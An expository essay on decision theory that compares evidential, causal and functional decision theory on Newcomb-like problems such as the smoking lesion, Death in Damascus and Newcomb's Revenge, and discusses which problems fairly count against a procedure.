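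Jeffrey came to reject the whole class of cases. In his version of Fisher's story, carriers of the bad gene have a 90% chance of smoking and a 20% chance of cancer, while everyone else has a 50% chance of smoking and a 1% chance of cancer. If 30% of people are carriers, the probability of cancer is 9.3% for those who go on smoking and 2.5% for those who quit. With his utilities, quitting is better by 1.8 for a smoker who doesn't know which gene she has. If she knew, continuing would be better, by 4.2 with the bad gene and by 4.96 with the good one. Jeffrey concluded that someone who believes such a story isn't really deciding anything, because her genes have already fixed her odds of smoking at 9 to 1 or 1 to 1, and she is trying to find out which.

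He also thought these problems include too many figures. Suppose 99% of one-boxers find the closed box full, 99% of two-boxers find it empty, and 99% of the people whose box is full are one-boxers. All three figures can be true only if half of all players take one box. An agent who accepts them for her own case must therefore give one-boxing a probability of 50% before she begins to deliberate. This second complaint is easy to answer, since EDT needs only the first two figures and the third can be left out. The complaint about commitment is harder to answer, because it applies to any story in which a hidden factor influences both the choice and the state.

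Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, avoid the smoking lesion because of the tickle defence and because it requires an agent who is unsure of her own desires. They use a blackmail letter instead. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to tell her that she is receiving the letter because either she has no termites and will pay the predictor $1,000, or she has termites and will refuse to pay.

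Anyone who receives the letter and pays has no termites, and anyone who receives it and refuses has them. EDT therefore values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, and recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. FDT also recommends refusing, because a procedure that led the agent to pay would make her get the letter when the house was sound instead of when it was infested, but termites would be just as likely. The termites don't affect her desires, so she has no urge that would reveal whether the house is infested.

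| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| Smoking lesion, urge unknown | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Smoking lesion, urge known | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| Blackmail letter | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

Newcomb's problem and the letter case have the same stakes, $1,000 against $1,000,000, and almost the same correlation. In Newcomb's problem the money depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, but in the letter case only the letter's arrival depends on such a prediction. FDT is the only one of the three procedures that advises giving up the $1,000 in one case but not the other.

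### Death in Damascus

In the cases so far, CDT's calculation is easy because one option is better in every state. Gibbard and Harper built a harder case from an old story about a man who meets Death in the market at Damascus. In Solomon's retelling (*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, 2025), Death is surprised to see the man and mentions that they have an appointment the next day. Death keeps a book, written weeks in advance and never wrong, that lists where each person will die. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he survives only if he avoids the city in the book.

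Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let q be the man's credence that the book has Damascus in it. According to CDT:

U(stay) = 10 × (1 − q)

U(flee) = 10 × q

Unlike in Newcomb's problem, CDT's recommendation here depends on q, and q depends on what the man expects to do. As he leans towards staying, he grows more confident that the book has Damascus in it, so fleeing looks better, and leaning towards fleeing makes staying look better in the same way. Philosophers call this *decision instability*. EDT avoids it because he expects Death to be in whichever city he picks, so both options are worth 0 and he may choose either.

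Many causal decision theorists respond with a model of deliberation based largely on Brian Skyrms's work. The agent calculates the value of each option and becomes somewhat more confident that he will choose the better one. He then revises his opinion of where Death will be accordingly and calculates again. He stops when another round would change nothing, which in this case is when he thinks he is equally likely to stay or to flee, with q at 1/2 and each city worth 5.

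So EDT and CDT are both indifferent between the cities, and the story doesn't yet separate them. Soares and Levinstein test whether a small cost will, by making survival worth $1,000 and fleeing cost $1. EDT recommends staying, since the agent will die in either city and may as well keep the dollar. A causal deliberator who starts out 90% sure he will stay values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899, and he ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay.

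It is less clear what he should then do. Soares and Levinstein report that James Joyce allows him either option, while Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT determines only what the man should believe. Soares and Levinstein themselves assume that he tosses a mental coin weighted to match his credences, so he sometimes pays $1 to flee to the city where Death is waiting. But a causal decision theorist can reject that assumption, so a firmer test requires a case where CDT's verdict doesn't depend on it.

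### A coin that Death cannot predict

Ahmed found such a case in *Dicing with Death* (2014). EDT and CDT are both indifferent between the cities, but EDT values each city at 0, while CDT values each at 5 once deliberation settles. EDT will therefore prefer an option worth slightly less than 5 to either city, and CDT will reject it. In Ahmed's case, a merchant offers, for a small fee f, to toss a fair coin that decides where the agent goes. Death can foresee whether the agent will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land.

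| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |
| Pay for the toss | 5 − f | 5 − f |

The bottom row is an average. Wherever Death is, the coin sends the agent to the other city half the time.

CDT never pays for the coin. The values of the two cities are 10 × (1 − q) and 10 × q, which add up to 10, so at least one city is always worth 5 or more, while the toss is worth only 5 − f. This holds at every stage of deliberation and for any fee above zero. How the agent breaks a tie between the cities doesn't matter, because buying the toss is never one of the tied options.

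If Death is right 99% of the time about people who don't use the coin, EDT values each city at 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The toss is worth 5 − f, so EDT recommends paying any fee below 4.9. FDT also recommends paying, provided Death's forecast comes from a model of the agent's reasoning. Soares and Levinstein, like Ahmed, find it obvious that the agent should pay, since a 50% chance of survival is far better than almost none.

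Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts the derivation but denies that paying is the only rational choice. One reason is that the agent may be able to randomise without paying. If she has a penny, she can toss it herself. William Harper also held that an agent who finishes deliberating with her mind evenly divided has turned herself into a chance device. CDT would then be right that she should refuse the merchant's offer. Ahmed's story needs the further stipulation that the merchant's coin is the agent's only way of being unpredictable.

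Given that stipulation, Lu asks how Death could know where an agent who follows CDT will go. The agent's choice will look random to her, because as soon as she could tell which city she was going to, she would have a reason to prefer the other. Death might extrapolate from her past behaviour, but she has never been in this position before, and her habits are a poor guide to what she will do after meeting Death. Death might instead simulate her, but Lu argues that a simulation would follow her reasoning only to the point where the two cities are equally good.

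The argument about simulation wrongly assumes that if the agent can't foresee how she will break the tie, a simulator can't either. Soares and Levinstein describe her mental coin as pseudo-random, so she can find no pattern in how it lands but Death can still work it out. A tie-break of that kind makes the story coherent. But Lu is right that the author has to specify it, because calling Death a good predictor doesn't settle whether Death can predict the tie-break.

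Lu also uses two penalty kicks to explain why paying seems so attractive. A goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties reads the kicker's face and muscles. The kicker has a gadget that will randomise the direction of her shot at the last moment but leave her with a small scar. In the first version, the goalkeeper watches until she kicks. She should clearly use the gadget, and CDT agrees, because it makes what he has read useless. In the second, he decides when she steps onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes, yet still saves 99%. Lu hopes most readers will agree that the gadget would now only give her a scar, and thinks that people who would pay the merchant have confused the two situations.

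The pair is well constructed because the two versions differ only in the timing of the prediction. But it won't persuade an evidential decision theorist, who would use the gadget in both versions. Kickers who shoot normally when the goalkeeper's eyes are shut score 1% of the time, while those who use the gadget should score about half the time. Anyone who already found the merchant's offer attractive will probably find the gadget attractive too.

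In a reply to Ahmed, also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz works out how much depends on what Death can foresee. The story has two random-looking processes, the merchant's coin and whatever breaks the tie in an undecided agent. Schwarz compares an agent who follows EDT with one who follows CDT and remains undecided until something breaks the tie.

| What Death can predict | Average result for CDT | Average result for EDT |
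|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − f |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − f |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does worse only in the third row, which is the version Ahmed needs. In the first two, CDT comes out ahead.

Schwarz isn't sure that CDT gives the advice in the third row. If Death can predict the tie-break, an undecided agent is certain to die, so remaining undecided is worth 0 to her. CDT values going to either city at 5, so she ought to move towards one of them. But as she does, the other looks better still. If she becomes sure that she will buy the toss, going straight to a city looks slightly better than paying. She never reaches a stable decision, which Schwarz, a self-described friend of CDT, finds "a little awkward". If he is right, the case fails Hadamard's first condition for being well-posed, because CDT gives no verdict on it. Ahmed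 could reply that a theory is defective if it gives no verdict on a coherent situation, but that is a different objection from saying that it gives bad advice.

### Cases aimed at one premise

An author can also build a case against a single step in an argument. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells do this to the usual argument for two-boxing. One premise is that taking both boxes *causally dominates* taking one, meaning that it dominates and the agent knows she can't influence which state obtains. The other is the principle that it is never rational to choose a causally dominated option. They are two-boxers themselves, but they think this principle is false.

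One of Spencer and Wells's counterexamples relies on the agent's limited knowledge. A firefighter can enter a burning building by any of three doors, and on the way she calculates the expected number of rescues for each. She then loses her notes and remembers that the middle door scored 9 and the other two scored 0 and 10, but not which was which. She has no time to repeat the calculation, so she should take the middle door. Unknown to her, the right-hand door gives a better result than the others in every state, but it would still be irrational for her to gamble on it. Philosophers who think decision theory applies only to ideal reasoners can dismiss this example, so Spencer and Wells also need one in which the agent makes no mistakes and forgets nothing.

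In a case called the Frustrater, an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes to thwart her.

| | Predicted box A | Predicted box B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The design is close to Ahmed's. Whatever the predictor has predicted, the two boxes together hold $100, so CDT always assigns at least one of them an expected value of $50 or more and never recommends the envelope, which holds $40. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and its errors are evenly divided, EDT assigns each box an expected value of 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50 and recommends the envelope. Spencer and Wells think the envelope is the only rational choice. They also rule out choosing by coin toss, for instance by having the predictor punish anyone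 who does so.

Solomon objects that the envelope is not only uncorrelated with a bad result but also the only option without risk, so people may prefer it simply because they dislike risk. To show that risk aversion is enough to explain the preference, he uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk-averse choice, which starts from an option's worst outcome and gives reduced weight to the chance of doing better. Suppose the agent's credence is 50% that the predictor expected her to take the envelope and 25% for each box, and that she squares the probability of each improvement. Box A has a 75% chance of giving her at least $50 and a 25% chance of giving her $100, so its value is 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25. A causal decision theorist who weighs risk this way takes the envelope.

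Spencer and Wells let risk vary along with the correlation. Solomon notes that his explanation doesn't extend to Ahmed's coin, because tossing it is as risky as choosing a city. His explanation also can't account for the case that Spencer and Wells built against the dominance principle.

In that case, the Semi-Frustrater, the agent presses a white button or a black one, with either hand, and gets whatever is in the box of that colour. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expects her not to choose and nothing in the other. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. The predictor scanned only half of her brain, so it is right about the colour 90% of the time when she uses her right hand but only 50% when she uses her left.

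| | Predicted white | Predicted black |
|---|---|---|
| White button, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| White button, left hand | $0 | $100 |
| Black button, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| Black button, left hand | $100 | $0 |

For each colour, using the right hand pays $5 more in both columns, so using the left hand is causally dominated, however risk-averse the agent is. But an agent who uses her right hand wins the $100 only 10% of the time, so she averages $15, compared with $50 if she uses her left. Spencer and Wells conclude that she should use her left hand and that the principle is false.

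The Semi-Frustrater differs from Newcomb's problem, although people who choose the dominated option end up richer in both. Spencer and Wells argue that one-boxers are richer in Newcomb's problem because they choose in better circumstances. They nearly always choose in a room with more than a million dollars in it, while two-boxers choose in a room with $1,000. In the Semi-Frustrater, every room contains $105, so better circumstances can't explain why left-handers end up richer.

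Spencer and Wells also explain why the principle fails here. A player in Newcomb's problem can know that she will take both boxes and still see that doing so has the highest causal expected value. Someone facing the Semi-Frustrater can't, because once she knows which button she will press with her right hand, the other button looks better. Spencer and Wells therefore replace the principle with a narrower rule: an agent must maximise causal expected value when she can know both what she will choose and that her choice maximises it. This rule still requires two-boxing, so they reject a premise of the argument for two-boxing but keep its conclusion.

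Soares and Levinstein attack the same principle by giving the man who met Death a third option, climbing Mount Olympus. The climb is worth $500 to him if Death is there and −$1 if not. Going to Damascus or Aleppo is worth $1,000 if he avoids Death and nothing if he doesn't. Climbing is worse than going to either city wherever Death is, so CDT rules it out. But Death always correctly predicts where the man will go, so he gets $500 if he climbs and nothing if he goes to either city. EDT and FDT therefore both recommend the climb.

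This case is simpler than the Semi-Frustrater, but it lets causal decision theorists give the same reply that Spencer and Wells give to one-boxers. If Death has gone to Olympus, the man could have had $1,000 in either city, whereas if Death has gone to Aleppo, only Damascus would have paid him anything. The climbers therefore had better options than the people who stayed below, and a defender of CDT can say that the climbers wasted those options.

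## Which problems may fairly count against a procedure

For any decision procedure, someone can invent a problem on which it loses. Suppose a predictor finds out which procedure each agent uses and puts $1,000,000 in the closed box unless the agent uses FDT. The open box holds $1,000, as in Newcomb's problem. Nobody gains by leaving the $1,000 behind, so everyone takes both boxes. FDT agents get $1,000 and everyone else gets $1,001,000. If the problem is rewritten with "CDT" in place of "FDT", CDT agents lose instead.

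In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that believing in FDT wouldn't leave anyone better off if a government tortured everyone who believed in it. He adds that even in the actual world, academic philosophers will think an FDT agent is silly, which will make her sad. A commenter replied that one could build such a case against any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no procedure can do well on every problem, and they set unfair problems aside when they compare FDT with its rivals.

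Defenders of CDT have long thought that Newcomb's problem is unfair. Gibbard and Harper granted that one-boxers tend to leave as millionaires and two-boxers don't. They concluded that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and "rewards predicted irrationality richly", irrational people will get rich. On this view, two-boxers lose for much the same reason as the FDT agents above, because whoever hands out the money has decided to punish them.

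### Paying for a decision or for the reasoning behind it

Yudkowsky's answer in *Timeless Decision Theory* starts with an agent who takes whichever option comes first in alphabetical order. In his Alphabetical Box problem, box A contains $1,000,000 if and only if the predictor believes the agent will choose her box alphabetically. Someone who takes box A because she calculated that it was better finds it empty. Alphabetizers therefore get richer than agents who maximise expected value, but few people would conclude that alphabetizing is more rational. An agent who could rewrite her own procedure might do well to become an alphabetizer before the predictor examines her, but Yudkowsky doesn't think this would count against the procedure she gave up.

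He calls a problem fair if doing worse than other agents on it counts against an agent's rationality. The agent must also be able to foresee that she will do worse, and she must do worse systematically, because a lottery winner may still have been foolish to buy the ticket. These conditions are still too weak. In Yudkowsky's version of the smoking lesion, a gene causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people want to chew gum, which gives some protection against them. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. A carrier who chews gum can foresee that she will do far worse than a non-carrier who doesn't, but the gene accounts for the difference, and she has made the right choice.

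Yudkowsky judges whether a problem is fair by whether its payoffs depend only on the agent's decision. The table shows what two agents receive for the same choice, assuming a perfect predictor.

| How the agent reaches her choice | Newcomb's problem: takes the closed box only | Alphabetical Box: takes box A |
|---|---|---|
| By calculating which option is better | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| By alphabetical order | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

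In Newcomb's problem, labelling the rows of the payoff table with the agent's options gives the same rows as labelling them with her reasoning, so an author can leave the reasoning out. Yudkowsky observes that nearly all published problems have tables with options as rows. Theorists would be outraged if someone defended a theory with a table that had theories as rows and gave that theory's followers a million dollars whatever they chose.

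This gives him a reply to Gibbard and Harper. A predictor that hated theories recommending one-boxing could inspect agents beforehand and leave the closed box empty for anyone who held such a theory. Those agents would lose whatever they decided. The predictor in Newcomb's problem instead fills the box for anyone who will take only that box, whatever their reasoning, even if they choose it only because that option comes first alphabetically.

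The reply shows that the predictor isn't prejudiced against a way of thinking, but it doesn't refute Gibbard and Harper. They hold that two-boxing is the rational decision, and if they are right, a predictor that penalises two-boxing penalises rational people, whatever its motives.

### The mechanism behind the payoffs

A record of past results can't show that payoffs depend on decisions alone. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who has taken vaccine A was ill for a week, and the few who took vaccine B were ill for a month, so the same decision has always had the same result. But there are two genotypes, and vaccine B makes people with the second one ill for only a day. By coincidence, none of them has taken it. Someone who has the second genotype and knows these facts would be foolish to take vaccine A.

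He therefore applies the test to the problem's *mechanism*, the method that computes each agent's payoff. The mechanism may use coin tosses and record changes in the world, but the only fact about the agent it may use is what she decides in some choice she faces during the problem. A predictor that fills the closed box for a random 90% of one-boxers passes the test, although some one-boxers get nothing. The vaccine problem fails because its mechanism uses the agent's genotype.

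A problem that passes is *decision-determined*. Yudkowsky also defines a narrower class of *action-determined* problems, in which the mechanism can use only acts the agent has already performed. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, since the act shows what she decided.

Newcomb's problem uses the agent's decision twice. Suppose the predictor fills the closed box or leaves it empty at 7 a.m., and the agent chooses at 8 a.m. Both classes allow her to be paid at 8 for the boxes she has taken, but only the wider class allows the box to be filled at 7 according to what she is going to do.

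| Problem | What the mechanism uses | Action-determined? | Decision-determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between a $1,000 button and a $10,000 button | The button she pressed | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem, with the box filled after she chooses | The boxes she took | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem | What she will take, then what she took | No | Yes |
| Chewing gum | Her gene and whether she chewed | No | No |
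| Alphabetical Box | How she reasons | No | No |

Nozick's version, with its rule against tossing a coin, isn't in either class.

Yudkowsky argues that no procedure can beat CDT on action-determined problems, because in them everything that depends on the agent's choice is an effect of it. For the wider class of problems, he invents an agent called Gloria, who knows the average payoff that goes with each decision and makes the decision with the highest average. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The averages are the same for all agents, so it seems no agent can do better than Gloria.

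Each class therefore favors a different theory, and calling a class fair comes close to choosing the winner. A defender of CDT has two reasons to prefer the narrower class. The first is that, as Yudkowsky admits, there is "a scent of justice" in holding agents accountable only for what they have done, and not for what someone else thinks they will do. The second is that people make decisions to bring about good effects through their acts. A predictor that responds to the decision in some other way adds a side effect, much as paying people to believe that the sky is green would give them a reward for the belief without making it rational.

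Yudkowsky uses the hitchhiker in the desert to answer the objection that such problems merely reward irrationality. Suppose the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol and he wants $100 for it. He cares only whether the hitchhiker will pay, not whether the hitchhiker is rational. People routinely predict one another's behaviour for reasons of their own, so the prediction's effect on the outcome isn't an arbitrary addition by a philosopher.

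That answers the charge of arbitrariness, but a real hitchhiker doesn't quite fit Yudkowsky's class either. Some people blush more readily than others because of how they reason, and some sincerely believe that they will pay and then don't. A driver who reads faces will respond to these things as well as to the decision. Yudkowsky calls the real case "decision-contaminated" and says that his definition of Gloria doesn't cover it. If the driver relied only on the hitchhiker's record of paying, the problem would be action-determined, and CDT could recommend paying now for the sake of future rides.

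His definition also excludes some of the problems that FDT's supporters use, because it covers only decisions that the agent faces at some point. In counterfactual mugging, an agent whose coin lands heads is paid for what she would have done on tails, a choice she never faces. A later definition counts a problem as fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies. Counterfactual mugging is fair by this definition, but so are some problems on which FDT does badly.

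### A predictor that simulates somebody else

The mechanism may not depend on how the agent reasons, but it may contain another agent, and Yudkowsky's definitions don't restrict how that other agent reasons. Suppose the predictor announces that it simulated an FDT agent facing this same problem and put the million in the closed box if and only if the simulated agent took one box. An FDT agent knows that her choice will match the simulation's, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent works out that the simulated agent took one box, so she takes both and gets $1,001,000.

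The difference is only $1,000 here, but it is much larger in another version, where the agent may take one of ten numbered boxes. The predictor has again simulated an FDT agent on the same problem, this time often enough to learn how likely that agent was to take each box. The predictor then put $1,000,000 in the box the simulated agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there was a tie.

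An FDT agent takes each of the ten boxes with some probability, and the simulated agent has the same probabilities. The money is in the box with the lowest probability, so her chance of getting it is the lowest of the ten. The probabilities add up to 1, so the lowest can't be more than 1/10. She does best by making them all equal, which gives her an expected $100,000. The tie means that the money is in box 1, so any other agent who can follow this reasoning takes box 1 and gets the million every time.

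The FDT agent can follow the reasoning too, but it doesn't help her. If FDT recommended box 1, the simulated agent would have taken it, the other nine boxes would have tied at zero, and the money would be in box 2.

Read literally, Yudkowsky's definition makes this problem action-determined, because the million is in box 1 whoever is choosing, and anyone who takes that box gets it. The problem is not specific to FDT, since an author can put any other procedure in the simulation. If the predictor simulates Gloria, she has to know which box contains the million and take it, but then the predictor would have put the money somewhere else. No agent can fit her description on this problem, so no agent does best on every decision-determined problem.

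In the Damascus story, Death also makes the agent's choice turn out badly, but this happens to every agent because the forecast is about whoever is choosing. The ten-box problem treats agents unequally because the simulated agent stays the same no matter who is choosing.

A rule against simulating one fixed procedure may be hard to apply, because a predictor could run a computation equivalent to FDT without anyone having labelled it as such. A rule broad enough to catch every case would also exclude ordinary opponents. Someone who plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an FDT agent also faces a fixed procedure, and theorists don't usually think that makes the game unfair.

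Other replies change the details of the problem. If the predictor has to estimate the ten probabilities by running the simulation many times, chance will decide which box comes up least often. The money is then equally likely to be in any box, and everyone has a 10% chance of finding it. The predictor could avoid this by examining the simulated agent's program and proving that the probabilities are equal, or by treating small differences as ties.

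FDT agents could also come in two randomly assigned versions, one that always takes box 1 and one that always takes box 2. If the predictor simulated the first version, the money is in box 2, and if it simulated the second, the money is in box 1. An FDT agent has a 50% chance of being the version that wins, and an outsider who doesn't know which version the predictor simulated can't do better. This works only if the predictor doesn't choose the version that matches the agent in front of it.

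If an always honest predictor announces that it has already simulated the agent, it must have told the simulated agent about an earlier simulation, and so on without end. It should instead say that either it has already run the simulation or the listener is the simulated agent. With that change, someone could write both the predictor and the agent as ordinary programs that finish running.

### An agent who can work out the forecast

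In the ten-box problem, outsiders win because they can work out what the predictor did. In Agent Simulates Predictor, this ability is a handicap. This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent, so the agent can calculate the prediction before choosing.

Suppose she calculates the forecast and then treats it as a known fact. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whichever forecast it was, so she takes both. The predictor can foresee this without simulating her, because it only has to know that she will calculate the forecast and respond this way. It leaves the closed box empty, and she gets $1,000. A less able agent, who can't calculate the forecast and takes one box, gets $1,000,000.

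A two-player game has the same structure. A person and a powerful predictor each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person can't simulate the predictor but has heard that it predicts very well, so she writes 9. The predictor foresees this, and its best reply is 1, since a higher number would earn it nothing. The person gets $9 and the predictor gets $1 because she can't predict its choice and it can predict hers.

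Whether Agent Simulates Predictor is fair depends on how its author specifies how the forecast is made. A weak predictor may be accurate about agents who use simple procedures and unreliable about those who use complicated ones. Two agents who both take one box could then be treated differently because of how they reasoned. That would break Yudkowsky's rule, even though the payoffs seem to depend only on the forecast and the choice.

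One way to defend the fairness of Newcomb's problem is to imagine a long series of such problems in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. Whatever program an agent runs, the predictor eventually learns how she chooses, so in the long run only her policy matters. But if she actually plays the earlier rounds, her choice in one round affects the predictions in later ones, which gives her a causal reason to take one box. The series then no longer tests quite the same thing as the single problem.

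On another view, a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. The number game resembles bargaining, where someone who can't be influenced often gets the larger share. But this view equates fairness with relevance, and a procedure might lose on a relevant problem without being at fault.

### What a definition has to include and exclude

A commenter on *Thoughts from a Two Boxer* (jaek, 2019) said that where to draw the line between fair and unfair problems was one of his biggest open questions in decision theory. One attempt to draw this line formally begins with four verdicts that a good definition should produce.

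| Problem | Required verdict |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is perfect or makes random errors 1% of the time | Fair |
| A predictor that rewards players who consciously endorse one-boxing, even if they misunderstand the instructions and take both | Unfair |
| A Prisoner's Dilemma between players who respond to each other's predicted choices in this problem and in other fair ones | Fair |
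| A Prisoner's Dilemma between players who respond to each other's predicted choices in unfair problems | Unfair |

A set of payoffs is fair if it depends on nothing about the players except their actions. This definition can't yield the last two verdicts, because both problems have the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and differ in how the opponent decides what to do.

The third verdict has to allow for a shrewd opponent who cooperates only with players who will cooperate in return but would betray someone who always betrays. This opponent wants to exploit unconditional cooperators, so it considers how the player would behave in another game. The fourth has to rule out a more indirect arrangement, in which one opponent cooperates only with blue-eyed players and a second cooperates only with players who would cooperate with the first. Sensible players will cooperate with the first only if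 they have blue eyes, so the second ends up rewarding eye colour even though it responds only to choices.

The proposed definition therefore requires a fair problem to have fair agents as opponents, as well as fair payoffs and one player whom the theorist is testing. A fair agent bases its choices only on its credences about what agents do in fair problems. This is circular, because fair agents are defined in terms of fair problems, which are themselves defined in terms of fair agents. Ranking agents by complexity and letting each consider only simpler ones could avoid the circularity, but it might exclude agents that theorists want to study.

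As its author points out, the proposal also lets an opponent hide prejudice in its credences, for instance by being certain, without evidence, that brown-eyed players will betray it. It is also unclear whether the definition excludes the ten-box problem, whose predictor responds only to what an agent would do.

### Newcomb's Revenge

The argument over fairness became more concrete with a problem that reverses the rule Newcomb's predictor follows. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes two boxes that look just like Newcomb's. A demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem, and has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if she would take both boxes there. Her choice here has no bearing on the contents, so everyone takes both. An agent who would take one box in Newcomb's problem gets $1,000, and one who would take two gets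 $1,001,000.

Schwarz calls this case Newcomb's Revenge and uses it against the claim that FDT agents generally do better. He sees no reason to consider it less fair than the original Newcomb's Problem, where the demon favours people with a one-boxing disposition instead of a two-boxing one.

Yudkowsky's definition does separate Newcomb's problem from Newcomb's Revenge. Newcomb's predictor responds to a choice the agent is about to make, whereas the demon responds to one she never faces. But his definition excludes counterfactual mugging for a similar reason, and a supporter of FDT who widens it to cover policies may end up including Newcomb's Revenge as well. That supporter could try to count only policies for situations that might arise within the problem, as tails might have in the mugging.

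Bentham's Bulldog raised the case again in 2026, and an online reply, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, examines how the demon gets its information. Suppose the demon simulates the agent and tells the simulated agent that this is Newcomb's problem. If the agent knows that such simulations exist, she can choose a policy for both the simulated and the real situation.

| | One box when told it is Newcomb's problem | Both boxes when told it is Newcomb's problem |
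|---|---|---|
| One box in Newcomb's Revenge | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The best policy is to take both boxes in both situations, and an FDT agent who knows the whole setup will adopt it. She loses only if the simulated agent is deceived into believing that it is in an ordinary Newcomb's problem.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* proposes to admit only problems in which agents know what simulations they might be in, and in which predictors have access to their actions but not to their decision theory. Without the first restriction, any procedure can be made to win. In a comment, its author gives a crude example in which an agent is told that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend A, so they lose to "Bad Decision Theory", which does the opposite of whatever CDT recommends.

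Deception can also help FDT. In a mirror image called Newcomb's Apology, the predictor simulates the agent in Newcomb's problem and fills the closed box if she takes only one box there. Everyone again takes both real boxes, but now the FDT agent gets $1,001,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,000. The essay suggests giving each possible problem a weight and adding up each procedure's weighted winnings.

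| Problem | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| A million for using CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| A million for using FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If the Revenge and the Apology have equal weights, they add the same amount to both totals. The last two rows cancel in the same way. Only Newcomb's problem is left, and FDT wins it by $999,000.

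The result depends on which problems form a pair. Schwarz pairs the Revenge with Newcomb's problem. If those two have equal weights and the others have none, CDT earns a total of $1,002,000 and FDT earns $1,001,000. Equal weighting has the same difficulty here as in Bertrand's chord problem, where the answer depended on which possibilities someone treated as equally likely.

The essay's pairing has something in its favour, though. The direct opposite of Newcomb's predictor would fill the closed box if it forecast that the agent would take both boxes in the problem she is actually facing. FDT would recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does, and both agents would get $1,001,000. Because the FDT agent adapts her choice to the predictor's rule, reversing that rule would penalize her for one-boxing only if the predictor used a misinformed simulation of her.

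Commenters questioned the restriction on deception. One asked why a predictor would tell its simulation the truth, since a simulated agent that knew its situation would be a poor guide to the real one's behavior. The reply was that each agent only has to know what simulations there might be, not whether it is one.

But then the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on what other problems the agent might be in. Suppose that in a small version, the open box contains $1 and the closed box may contain $1,000. In a large version of the Revenge, the prizes are $1 million and $1 billion, and the billion depends on what the agent would do in the small problem. An FDT agent who thinks she is in the small problem gains $999 by taking one box. But if she is the simulation in the Revenge, taking one box costs the real agent $1 billion. If she cares equally about both outcomes, she should take both boxes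 unless she thinks the Revenge is at least roughly a million times less likely than the small problem. Anyone posing the small problem therefore has to say what other problems the agent might be in, much as anyone posing counterfactual mugging has to deal with No-mega.

Another commenter argued that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair on a causal reading of "useful", because taking both boxes is then the most useful thing to do and the predictor punishes agents for doing it. On the same reading, the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma is fair. A third commenter suggested that each theory has its own notion of a fair problem. Outcomes must depend on the agent's decision evidentially for evidential theorists, causally for causal theorists, and logically for FDT's supporters. In his view, none of these notions makes Newcomb's problem unfair in itself, though the theories will judge its outcomes differently.

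The causal reading is consistent, but using it to defend CDT is circular, because it counts a loss as unfair whenever the loser did what CDT recommends. Supporters of FDT face the same objection if they call a problem fair because its payoffs depend on the output of a procedure. Both sides can agree that the Alphabetical Box is unfair, but they have no agreed definition that would settle whether Newcomb's problem is unfair too.

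### Weighting problems by how often they arise

Wei Dai proposes dropping the distinction between fair and unfair problems. He thinks theorists should look for the procedure that makes the best trade-offs among the problems that people and the agents they build will actually face. On this view, an unfair problem that occurs often should count for more than a fair one that never occurs.

For Newcomb's problem and its Revenge, the calculation is simple. Let n be how often an agent meets the first and r how often she meets the second. Using the winnings in the table above, FDT's advantage over CDT is:

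n × $999,000 − r × $1,000,000

FDT does better if the Revenge is rarer than the original by just over one part in a thousand. A commenter on Schwarz's blog argued that it is far rarer, because people often judge someone's character before trusting her, so trustworthy people do well, while hardly anyone sets out to reward people for being untrustworthy in some other situation. One reply was that this argument may depend on too simple a view of what people want. Many people are like the hitchhiker who values keeping her word, so their choices may not be Newcomb-like problems at all. Schwarz holds that nobody can say which disposition would do better without more information about the world.

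Wei Dai argues that this ignorance is a reason not to settle on a formal procedure too early. People may later learn more about which problems they and their agents will face, so in Dai's view they should remain able to reason about decision theory and build agents that can too.

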